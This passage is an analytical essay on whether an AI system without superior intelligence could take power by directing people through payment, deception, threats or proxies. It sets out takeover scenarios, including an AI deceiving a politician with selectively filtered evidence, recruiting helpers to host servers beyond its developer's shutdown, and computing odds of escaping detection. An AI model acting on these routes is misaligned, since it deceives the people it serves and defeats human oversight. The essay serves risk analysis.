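# Can an AI System Achieve Large Effects by Directing People, Without General or Superior Intelligence?

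## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Many accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) assume a system far more intelligent than people. A rival argument is that a system with modest abilities could also have very large effects if it could get people to act for it by persuading, deceiving, paying or threatening them. As a minimal example, suppose a program can affect the outside world only by sending messages and money. It posts a job on a gig-work site, offering 40 dollars to collect a parcel from a locker at the railway station, carry it across town and photograph it on the doorstep. A courier does the job and the program pays her. The program did not have to be more intelligent than the courier to get the parcel delivered.

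Nobody disputes that an AI system can get some things done by directing people, and AI agents that hire people for small jobs already exist. The dispute is over whether a system could progress from directing couriers to directing accountants, army officers and ministers, and what it would have to be good at to do so.

An unwitting helper is a person who does a task without knowing the purpose it serves, such as a courier who doesn't know what her parcel is for. A human proxy knows that an AI system is behind the task and has decided to further its aims, or hopes to gain power with its help. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and dictators, uses "human proxy" for someone whom an AI system helps to take over a country. It suggests that the system would back many such people and give more support to those who made progress. A proxy contributes judgement and contacts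 and has ambitions of her own, while an unwitting helper contributes only labour and has to be kept from learning the task's purpose.

The program cannot fully watch what she does in either case. She might open the parcel, sell it, fake the photograph or go to the police. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people who act for you to do what you want when you cannot fully observe them. Employers and dictators face it too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI surveillance to ease the problem for future dictators, which seems plausible for someone who already controls a state and its cameras, but such surveillance does little for a program with one courier.

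Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Social engineering, a term from computer security, is getting people to grant access, money or information by exploiting their trust, fear or habits. A common example is a caller who claims to be from the IT department and asks for a password. Offering someone 40 dollars for an honest errand is barely persuasion, and ordinary wages might achieve much of what the debate attributes to brilliant rhetoric.

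### Ability and power

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains confuses it with power, Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When he used this definition in a conversation, someone replied that it would put Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at the top of the list of living minds and make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Power, on his account, comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. Inventive ability doesn't guarantee that kind of power, as shown by Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died a pauper.

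The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines intelligence and power separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He uses "intelligence" to mean being good at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly leaves "achieving objectives" out of the definition. Power is whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, passwords, votes and a loyal staff are all power in this sense.

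If ability and power are separate, a system of middling ability might hold a lot of power, just as an heir of middling ability can own a shipping line. Great ability also need not bring great power, an objection the computer scientist Ernest Davis made in his review of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set the terms for much of this debate. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, quotes Davis's argument that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power, so a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with more ability but not correspondingly more power. One reader of Patel's essay replies that thousands of copies of one model, which understood technology as well as a physicist and people as well as a politician, would find a way to get the power they lacked. That may be right, but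 it describes a system that is both very broad and very able, so it doesn't address whether a more modest system could hold a lot of power.

### Breadth and level

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system performs well on one kind of task, such as persuasion, and poorly on most others. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) (AGI means artificial general intelligence) adds a practical sign of narrowness: when the context changes a little, a human usually has to reprogram the system before it works again. This matters for any system that deals with people, because people change the context constantly. For example, a courier sent to a locker may write back that it is empty and a guard is asking questions, and the system then has to decide what to do.

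Two questions follow, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

- The breadth question: does a system need general intelligence, or would a narrow system do?
- The level question: must a system be more able than people, or would human-level ability or less do?

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems separately by breadth and by level of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper levels for general systems: "competent" means matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" means outperforming everyone. A narrow system can also reach the upper levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the table that lists the chess engine Stockfish as narrow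 and superhuman. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the classification's yes-or-no treatment of generality and propose five degrees of it. "Narrow" and "general" are best read as the two ends of a range.

General intelligence and superior intelligence are different, and either can exist without the other. Stockfish beats every human at chess but cannot write a letter. An ordinary office manager can plan a budget, calm an angry client and learn new software without being superior to other people.

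The level and breadth questions also apply to persuasion. If an AI system about as able as that office manager talked its way into control of a firm, that would show that effects of that size don't require superior ability. The breadth question would remain open, because the system might have relied on an office manager's other abilities, such as noticing that the finance director is lying. Suppose instead that a system did enormous damage with only one skill, writing appeals that almost nobody could refuse. Breadth would then seem unnecessary, but the system's one skill would be far above human level. This skill is usually called superpersuasion, the ability to persuade far better than the most persuasive humans.

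The distinction also limits what human examples can show. Every swindler and demagogue had general intelligence, so their successes are decent evidence that moving a lot of people doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but almost no evidence about a system that can only talk. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, has the same limit. He argues that human-level systems in huge numbers would be dangerous enough, but he assumes that those systems have general intelligence.

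Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed what a narrow AI system could do in finance. One worried that a trading system could gather trillions and then disrupt the world economy. Another replied that governments would permanently shut the stock markets before they tolerated that, and people would go back to signing for shares in person. Whichever of them is right, a narrow system that excels at one activity is vulnerable if its opponents stop taking part, because coping with that requires a different skill.

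### How large an effect

"Large effects" covers a wide range, and an argument that works for one size can fail for the next. Five sizes are worth keeping apart:

1. One act by one person. The courier delivers the parcel, or a clerk resets a password for a stranger.
2. Serious harm through a group. Several people, who may never hear of each other, together do something that kills, injures or ruins many others.
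3. Control of an organisation. The system settles what a company, agency or armed group does, and the staff keep carrying it out.
4. Control of a state. The same, with police, army, courts and treasury, most likely through a proxy who holds office.
5. Control that no longer depends on human cooperation. Machines do the necessary work, so people cannot end the arrangement by refusing to take part.

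The steps differ in difficulty. A single act only has to succeed once, and a system that fails with one courier can write to another. Control of an organisation has to last, even though staff can tell each other what they notice. A state controlled through a proxy still depends on people: officers can disobey, and the proxy can change his mind or die. Takeover here means an AI system gaining control over human affairs that people can no longer reverse. It therefore requires more than control of a state, at least while the system needs people to run the power stations.

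A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI system would do with its power if it could persuade anyone of anything but could not run civilisation without humans, and how the result would differ from a chief executive getting everyone to live by his values. Another commenter answered that the system would convince people that it was safe, speed up the development of robots that could run things without humans, and then take over. That is a possible route, but it depends on a technology that the system cannot supply by itself and that people would have to keep building for it.

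### Ways of getting cooperation

A system can get people to act in at least six ways, which have very different requirements: argument, deception, payment, threats, attachment and authority.

To persuade by argument, a speaker needs fluent language, some knowledge of the subject and a fair guess at what the listener already believes and wants. Argument works best when the request is in the listener's interest, or at least in line with her values, and when it is neither, the speaker has no honest argument left. Success may also depend on who is speaking. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* wrote that words that work for a large, frightening man may fail for a child, or for a speaker that people take to be an AI.

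An AI system that deceives people doesn't need a good case for what it asks them to do, but it has to maintain the deception. That takes little effort for a single lie to one courier, but a cover story that has to last for months among people who talk to each other requires consistent memory, supporting documents and a sense of what each person could check.

Paying people takes the least conversational skill, but it requires money, a way to transfer it and a way to check that the work was done, which brings back the principal-agent problem. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with plenty of funds and merely "human-comparable" social manipulation could probably recruit the AI researchers it would otherwise need extraordinary charm to win over. If so, persuasive skill matters less, and the hard part becomes earning or stealing the funds.

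A threat works only if the target fears the threatened outcome and believes the system can bring it about. Blackmail requires damaging information, and a threat of violence requires someone willing to carry it out. Either one gives the target a strong reason to look for help, so the system also has to judge who will keep quiet. Cold Takes lists blackmail and other threats among the ways of recruiting human allies, along with manipulation, deception and genuine promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. Such a promise offers a delayed reward, which has value only to a person who expects the AI systems to win.

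When people become attached to an AI system, they do much of the work themselves. The system needs a manner that people like, time, and enough memory to keep a relationship going. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* lists romantic love, religious awe and the feeling of being intellectually special among the appeals a system could use. A commenter there imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, that several talented people grow fond of and then promote on their own initiative. This requires about as little planning by the system as any proposal does, but it also gives the system little control over what its admirers do. The same commenter doubts that the scheme would attract the engineers and security experts it would need, because in the commenter's experience they seem unusually resistant to falling for a chatbot.

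Authority is the easiest means of directing people to use, but often the hardest to get. Software that assigns shifts in a warehouse directs the staff without persuading anyone, because the employer has given it that role. A system without such a role has to be given one or impersonate someone who has it, and impersonation involves all the work of keeping up a deception.

### Where the dispute began

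Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made persuasion a standard part of the theory of AI risk. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the book lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people and institutions do. Bostrom counted a system as having this superpower only if its skill at manipulation far exceeded its rivals' skill and its targets' ability to cope. In his main scenario, the system is already superintelligent by the time it manipulates outsiders. He also thought that building a machine with even one superpower probably meant solving the whole problem of AI, though he could imagine a specialised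 engineering system as an exception. Yet one of his examples, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that directing people may not require superior intelligence. In it, an AI system uses superhuman skill to design a new technology, then needs someone to assemble the first ingredients. Bostrom remarked that finding a gullible person on the internet to mix them takes no more than human intelligence.

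Carlsmith requires less breadth. His report defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and persuasion and manipulation. He does not require AGI, because he thinks a system could fall short of it and still be capable enough for its power-seeking to be worth taking seriously as a route to human disempowerment. In a footnote he adds that people use the term "AGI" in several ways, and that the usual contrast with narrow AI too easily conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. Several smaller systems working together can meet his standard, but they must still beat the best humans at something that matters. His other conditions require some breadth, because he worries about systems that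 also make plans and have "strategic awareness", meaning they can work out the effects of gaining computing power, or of people trying to switch them off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, lacks this awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A system that was superhuman at persuasion and understood nothing else would seem to have advanced capability but still fall outside the class that concerns him. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold for capability, and he warned that some of the systems that meet it might not be all that threatening.

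## The argument that directing people can replace superior intelligence

Authors who think that directing people can replace superior intelligence argue for it in different ways, but most of them draw on some version of the following premises:

1. People already control the physical means of causing large effects, such as laboratories, weapons, power stations, banks and data centres.
2. Someone else can get people to use those means for purposes that they don't know about or wouldn't share.
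3. Getting people to do this takes no more than human ability.
4. So a system with human ability, or less, could cause large effects.

Few people would dispute premise 1, and every successful fraud supports premise 2. Premise 3 is harder to assess, because "human ability" could mean the ability of an ordinary office manager, of the most gifted demagogue of the century, or of a whole organisation. A system that only matched the office manager would presumably achieve much less than one that matched either of the others. The conclusion also goes beyond premise 3 by adding "or less". Small errands like the courier's give this addition some support, but controlling a company is a much larger effect.

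*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, illustrates premise 1 by comparing an AI system among people to a human among lions. Humanity dominates lions, but lions would tear apart a single human who had nothing to build with. The FAQ argues that a single clever AI system among billions of people would not be as helpless, because it would have all of human civilisation to work with, including its people as well as its technology.

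The FAQ also treats two human successes as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. Hitler took over a continent, partly through his oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, posted the design to an internet forum, kept a stock of the currency and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it. Neither was superintelligent, so the examples also seem to support premise 3. But Nakamoto is a poor example of directing people, since he got rich by designing something they wanted to use. Hitler's case, like that of the conquistadors who won empires with the help of local allies, is an exceptional success, so it is a poor guide to what a typical system with human ability would achieve.

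### Human-level systems in very large numbers

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that human-level AI systems would be dangerous in large enough numbers, even if no individual system were exceptional. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

His numbers draw on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI system capable of transforming the world. Karnofsky supposes that such a system arrives around 2036 and can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ of them per second. The computation that went into training would then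 pay for a great deal of running:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number, perhaps into the billions, by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

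Only the ratio of the two inputs matters here, so the result is as uncertain as they are. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If a copy needed ten times as much computation and the training run stayed the same size, the developer could run about 30 million copies for a year, which would still be more than ten times the US armed forces. An error of that size wouldn't do much damage to the argument. (Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would give him a larger population, but at a later date.)

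People can switch off the servers that a population of AI programs runs on. The copies therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, in return for valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Because the headquarters would officially belong to humans, the authorities would find it hard to notice the danger or do anything about it.

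He also considers a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level systems. One of these could copy itself a few times by breaking into servers, recruit a few allies and start making money. Eventually, the allies could be running a huge number of copies on its behalf. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on the financial markets.

The human allies in Karnofsky's argument do fairly little. A few owners and tenants supply property, servers and legal cover, while the AI systems do the research, earn the money and develop the weapons. Karnofsky doesn't think the allies are strictly necessary, because the systems might deceive the company whose servers they already run on, or rent server time by posing as an ordinary customer. His argument supports premise 1 in that people hold the property rights, and premise 2 in that some of them would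 lend those rights out. But it depends mostly on the size of the AI workforce, so it is much weaker for a system that also has to rely on people for skilled work.

Each copy has general ability, so the argument bears only on whether superior intelligence is needed, and what it shows depends on whether the system is one copy or all of them. No single copy is more able than a person, but 300 million copies working together could do far more than any human organisation, and one could reasonably call that superior ability. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would cooperate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and postpones the question of why this would happen.

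One reply is that the scenario neglects geopolitics. Between 2022 and 2036, the United States and China would compete fiercely over chips, raw materials and AI research, and each might see it as a near-existential threat if only the other had human-level AI. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about 10 trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output, so a government would probably pay for the system and decide what it did. The first country to succeed might expect its monopoly to last between six months and two years. Under that pressure, it might use the hardware to work on drones, mines and surveillance, and have much less use for the commercial research Karnofsky has in mind.

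The same reply raises a management problem. A trading firm that suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before it got much out of them, and its new products would still need trials, regulatory approval and customers. More powerful AI systems might do the supervising, and scientific research may be easier to divide up than most office work, so the problem could just be a delay.

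The geopolitical point doesn't clearly make people safer, though. Rival states might build research sites that have their own power supply and can survive missile strikes, and staff them with isolated, strongly nationalistic people. Such a site would make a good AI headquarters, and no AI system would have had to persuade anyone to build it. A government that thinks its rival is about to win may also hand over things it could not have been persuaded to give up in calmer times. The critic who makes this reply still finds an AI takeover plausible, and doubts that this conclusion depends on there being hundreds of millions of copies.

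### Backing many would-be rulers

People have a much larger role in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the essay on AI and dictators that proposes a portfolio of human proxies. The essay grew out of a conversation in which the author's friend argued that there is more or less an efficient market for power. On this view, anyone who tries to take a lot of power meets resistance from others who want it or want to keep it, and society, unlike a computer under attack, adapts to new tricks. The essay answers that some people have taken over countries anyway, and that an artificial superintelligence could do whatever a human dictator could.

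One objection is that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte never fully took over, because other people always constrained them. The essay replies that they had as much power as an AI system would need. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military required, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI system with that much influence over a state could have people build machines that would eventually replace them. Control of a state would then be a step towards takeover, and the constraints on the dictator would matter only if they stopped people from building the machines.

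The essay responds at greater length to the objection that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, but an AI system could also wait for years and try to destabilise a society in the meantime. According to the essay, much of Leninism is advice on how to do that. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Openly wanting that much power is rare in the population but much less rare among dictators, which suggests that their efforts made some difference.

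That inference seems right, but it doesn't help much with choosing proxies. Almost every dictator may have been extremely ambitious even if only one in ten thousand extremely ambitious people becomes a dictator. The essay concedes that most of them fail, so it proposes a portfolio. A wider portfolio makes it more likely that somebody succeeds, but it also adds people who might reveal the plan, so the odds depend on secrecy as well as the number of attempts.

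The examples also differ from the plan in that the dictators themselves gave the speeches and outmanoeuvred their rivals, while the AI system would be backing someone else. It would have to find promising people, advise them, pay them and keep them useful once they held office. The closest human comparison is probably a rich patron or a foreign intelligence service, and the essay gives no examples of either. The historical record therefore supports premise 3 more strongly for seizing power in person than for seizing it through someone else.

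The essay also suggests a shorter route, in which a system would first try to win over the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect good things from AI and to be fond of what they have helped to create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, and their chat services reach nearly a billion people. With such an executive's help, a system could distribute spyware and use the chat services to look for more recruits. The system would need to be good at persuading one person, whose staff already follow instructions. But the staff would have to go along with some very odd instructions, and many of them know how to inspect the software.

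The essay's title refers to only slightly superhuman persuasion, but most of the essay concerns a superintelligence, so its argument doesn't settle how capable the system must be. One commenter addresses this question more directly, pointing out that persuading others has long mattered for human reproduction, so evolution may have optimised the human mind for it far more than for mathematics. Superhuman mathematicians might then arrive long before superhuman persuaders. The commenter wasn't sure of this, since language models already write good legal arguments. If the commenter is right, an AI system may have to rely on roughly human persuasive ability for quite a while, which makes premise 3 more important.

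Another commenter thinks that five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they could trust each other completely through a shared go-between. An AI system in that role would contribute very little cleverness. It would mainly need to have each member's trust and carry messages between people who might never otherwise have cooperated. Ordinary human organisers do this all the time, which gives some support to the idea that modest ability could be enough, at least for what five people can do.

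### Trust earned by good advice

The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI system need not resemble a salesman. The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI assistant has long given her excellent advice. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs while her approval rating collapsed. Since then she has listened when it disagrees with her.

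Now the assistant falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the following month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report shows that his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, and constituents write in about the very issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the assistant for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest available. Most of this material comes from the same AI system or has passed through it, but to her it looks like confirmation from several independent sources. The assistant has told her other surprising things that turned out to be true, so she has no reason to single this one out for doubt.

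An AI system could persuade people without being eloquent, because people tend to believe sources that have been right before, things that those around them believe, and things they have heard many times. An assistant used by a whole government would benefit from all three. It could also mislead without stating anything false, by showing some evidence and leaving out the rest. The essay claims only that most people would come to believe something slightly crazy, such as the story about the adviser, and expresses doubt that an AI system could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. A smaller claim of this kind is easier to believe, and a false accusation at the right moment could be enough to remove someone who stood in the way.

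She might not be persuaded even if someone told her the truth. The adviser could defend himself in person, but according to the essay, she would probably treat his defense as one argument against many. The essay cites how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. A second AI system might expose the first one's lie, but only if it had a reason to do so and could see the relevant evidence. Even then, she might attribute the disagreement to an ordinary error.

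She could also stop trusting the assistant, but that would put her at a disadvantage. According to the essay, officials who check everything will work more slowly than officials who trust their AI systems, and will lose out to them. This is the part of the argument that relies most on superior ability. Ignoring an adviser puts you at a serious disadvantage only if the adviser is much better than the alternatives, which the essay assumes. Its setting comes from a tabletop exercise in which AI systems outperform people at every remote task and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

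Much of the rest could work with a less capable system. Human advisers have long gained influence by being right often and by controlling what reaches the person they advise, and a system about as able as a good chief of staff might do the same. But it could hardly be a narrow system. The politician trusts her assistant because it was right about infrastructure and then helped her recover her standing with voters. A program that could only write persuasive messages would have no such record. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that superior intelligence is unnecessary than to the claim that general intelligence is unnecessary.

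The essay proposes some defences that would make the trick harder. Governments could have competing AI systems check each other's claims, and avoid large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate their stories. The author isn't confident that these defences would be enough.

### Persuasion without general ability

A narrow system can direct people in at least one setting. In 2022, researchers at Meta built Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their forces. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 human players, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. It won partly by predicting what the other players intended and fitting its messages to those predictions. An earlier program, which played a version of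 the game without conversation and had learned only by playing against itself, did very badly against opponents trained on human play.

Cicero shows that negotiating with people doesn't always require general intelligence. But its task was much easier than that of the politician's assistant, because every player had come to make alliances and the rules fixed everything an ally could do. Outside the game, an ally might ask for a contract or phone a lawyer.

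Burtell and Woodside give several reasons why AI systems might become stronger persuaders than people, few of which require much intelligence. A system can draft many replies and choose the one most likely to work. It doesn't get tired or lose patience, can check in with someone as often as useful, and can learn from its conversations with everyone else. It could also talk to millions of people individually in a short time, while a human campaign relies on volunteers and on supporters passing the message on.

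AI systems also have disadvantages, since they have no body language or first-hand experience, and people may distrust a machine or the company behind it. In 2023 Burtell and Woodside left open whether these disadvantages would outweigh the advantages. They also distinguished opinions, the answers people usually give to a question, from attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid something. They expected the most dangerous effects to come from changes in attitudes, which are closer to what people do. A system could be very good at changing people's answers and still get hardly anyone to act.

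Their account of how people might lose control does not require a system with a plan. If AI systems were more persuasive than, say, 99 per cent of humans and held most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs might start to follow the systems' output. What people believed might then depend on the few people who run the systems, or on what the systems have an incentive to promote. For example, people might come to hold beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as customers. This would be a large effect from a narrow ability that some humans could match, although no system would be directing people towards an aim of its own.

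*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explores a similar possibility. It starts from a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that people might one day give a system any conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Such a tool needn't be good at anything else, or be an agent (a system that pursues its own goals).

The people most affected might be the users. Kokotajlo said in discussing the post that many people would happily use a tool to become more faithful to an ideology they already held, though few would ask one to convert them to something absurd. The tool would help each ideology keep and recruit members, and ideologies whose supporters controlled the technology platforms would have a further advantage. He thought even effects of a few percentage points could matter a great deal to society.

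He compared two ways in which an AI system might lead people to conquer the world for a strange goal. In the first, a general and highly persuasive system wins people over and directs them. The soldiers, engineers and financial managers are all human, so it looks as if one group of people is conquering the others. In the second, some people set a persuasion tool, as a joke, to make them want as many paperclips as possible, and then keep using it on themselves so that they never stop wanting paperclips. Here people also do the planning and supply the strategic understanding, while the tool only persuades. He called the second story extremely unrealistic, but it shows how a narrow system could in principle have a huge effect, with people supplying all the general intelligence involved.

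Kokotajlo labels the post itself speculation, and the outcome he expects is much milder than the ones in these stories. He thinks persuasion tools will improve slowly while defences improve too, so that collective reasoning gets worse, though not massively. He quotes a remark at the start that if clever arguments become a security risk, people may defend themselves by ignoring the arguments and judging whether the speaker seems friendly, based on signs of group membership that are hard to fake. That would reduce the power of skilled arguers, but also the usefulness of honest argument.

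Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this process wouldn't spread arbitrary goals, because people adopt some values, which he called "attractive", more easily than others. Someone who uses a persuasion tool to promote paperclips has to compete with people using equally good tools to promote religion, national pride or a comfortable life, and will almost certainly lose. The values that win will probably be fairly close to ones that were already common. Christiano therefore saw the problem as one of which values win when conditions change, and AI as one of many things that might change them. He also argued that persuasive skill matters relative to the other skills that shape the future, since otherwise education, which makes people better at arguing, would be just as worrying.

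Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips. He was less sure that common values would remain dominant, because technology might change conditions faster than values could adapt, and he saw little reason to think that attractive values would be good ones. This leaves many concerns, including fanaticism that serves nobody's long-term interests, but they differ from the concern about an AI system achieving its own goals. In the same discussion, he conceded that including "AI takeover without AGI or agency" in the post's title had been a mistake.

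Christiano's objection is a serious problem for a system that has unusual aims and can only persuade, because it would have to convert people to something they don't find attractive. The objection is much weaker against a system that pays or deceives people. The courier doesn't have to care what the parcel is for, and the politician in the previous example dismisses her adviser for reasons of her own. But using payment or deception for anything larger than an errand requires planning and memory, which a tool that only writes persuasive arguments doesn't have. One reader of Kokotajlo's post thought that someone could perhaps make a case for takeover by a narrow system with goals of its own, but had never really seen anyone make it.

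## What a plan carried out by people still requires

To make a case for takeover by a narrow system with goals of its own, someone would have to show that such a system could do everything that working through people involves. Persuading them is only one part of it. A plan of any size has about seven steps:

1. Choose a task that brings the goal nearer.
2. Find people who can do it.
3. Induce them to do it.
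4. Check that they did it.
5. Coordinate the work, so that each part is ready when someone else needs it.
6. Avoid exposure, including to the helpers themselves.
7. Recover when something fails.

A single errand like the courier's takes little coordination or secrecy. At the other extreme, Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that a plan to take over the world might involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected.

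### An example: renting a server room

Suppose an AI system has some money, can send messages, and needs servers that its developer cannot switch off. In Karnofsky's argument, human allies provide roughly that.

The system's goal may be simply to keep running, which doesn't specify steps such as leasing a building. The system has to work out that the developer could shut it down, that it could run on other machines, and that those machines would need a building, electricity and a network connection. Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" is essentially this kind of reasoning. A program that only writes persuasive messages couldn't reason this way, but a person could do the reasoning and give the program the result.

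The system now needs a tenant to sign the lease, an electrician, and someone to unpack and connect the servers. Software that ranks applicants on a job site could find the electrician, because anyone can look up her licence. The tenant is harder to find, because he needs a good credit record and must be unlikely to ask many questions about his employer.

To induce them, the system pays. The tenant becomes "site manager" of a small data storage company, on a decent weekly wage. A narrow system could write the advertisement, answer questions about the job and agree on the pay, as long as the questions stayed close to the subject. (He asks whether he can bring his dog.)

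A photograph of the finished room could show somebody else's servers, but once the machines are online, the system can log in and test them without relying on the site manager's word. A narrow program can check any work with a measurable result like this one. It can't check whether the wiring will start a fire next month, or whether the site manager told the landlord the truth about how much electricity the company would use.

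Suppose a company is installing servers in a rented building. The electrician cannot begin until the landlord agrees to a larger power supply, the landlord wants proof of insurance, and the insurer wants to know what the company will keep in the building. Meanwhile, the servers arrive and there is nowhere to put them. Ordinary project software can order the tasks once somebody has listed them, but an AI system needs some knowledge of insurers to recognize that the insurer's question has added a task.

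Then people start to wonder about the company. The site manager wants to meet his boss, the bank asks who owns the company, and the electrician finds it odd that a storage business has no other staff. Each has seen a different part of the plan, and two of them talk to each other, so the system has to remember what it told each person and judge what they could conclude together. This would probably be the hardest item on the list for a narrow system, because people could ask about anything.

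In the third week the site manager sells two of the servers and stops answering messages. The system could easily retry by hiring someone else. But if he stole the servers because nobody from the company ever turned up in person, his replacement may well do the same. Calling the police would bring more questions about who owns the company.

An ordinary office manager could do all of this, so a plan of this size doesn't seem to require superior intelligence, but it does seem to require a good deal of breadth. A narrow system could do the inducing and some of the finding and checking, but the rest draws on general knowledge of how landlords, banks and employees behave. Several narrow programs together might carry out the plan if it were the same every time. Large-scale fraud can work like this, with software sending the messages, but a person supplies the breadth by writing the script.

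### How the odds change with the number of people

Large numbers can make up for weak persuasion when a plan needs only one helper. If each approach succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 300 approaches succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But each approach also gives somebody a chance to report it. If 0.5% of them lead to a report, the chance that none of the 300 does is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

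So the system will almost certainly find its helper, and will probably get reported as well. It can improve its odds by approaching people one at a time and stopping at the first success. Each attempt is twice as likely to succeed as to be reported, so a success comes before any report about two times in three. If the system needs five helpers and a single report ends the plan, its chance of recruiting all five falls to (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. The ratio of successes to reports matters most, and a system can improve it as much by choosing its targets well as by writing better messages.

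Secrecy gets harder as the group grows. If 50 helpers must all stay silent and each of them talks with a probability of 2%, the secret holds with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

With 200 helpers, this drops to under 2%.

These figures assume that each person responds independently of the others, which is rarely quite true. If the message contains a mistake that everybody notices, all 300 approaches fail. If everyone reacted identically, 300 approaches would have the same 1% chance of success as one. A job site that warns its users after the first report also makes further reports more likely. But helpers who share a reason for keeping quiet, such as fear of prison, may all stay silent, and 36% would then be too low.

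The main reply to the secrecy calculation is that unwitting helpers have little to report. The courier can tell the police only that she carried a parcel. If only five of the 50 helpers know anything damaging, the chance that all five stay silent is about 90%. Keeping helpers unaware of the plan works well for errands but less well for skilled work, because an accountant has to see the accounts. An investigator who talks to enough of the unwitting helpers may also work out the plan, even if none of them knew it.

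A system might also decide that such odds aren't worth it. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on systems being able to take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, the choice of whether to seek power is much more complicated. A system with modest abilities that expects somebody to report it almost four times in five, and expects its developer to retrain or delete it afterwards, may do better by not seeking power.

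### Whether words are enough

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that a machine could achieve much with words. He says that no machine, however intelligent, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Intelligence sometimes fails to make up for a lack of means. A superhuman chess program playing with half its pieces would probably lose to a mediocre human, and a system confined to a short conversation may be similarly handicapped.

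How much this matters depends on what people think persuasion could achieve. One scale for sorting out the disagreement has six levels.

| Level | What the system can get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Accept some claims, though fewer than a friend or a decent salesman could get them to accept | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
| Ordinary human | Whatever a friend or the best car salesman in town could | Much persuasion consists of giving people something, and a program may have nothing to give |
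| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to its cause | Famous leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
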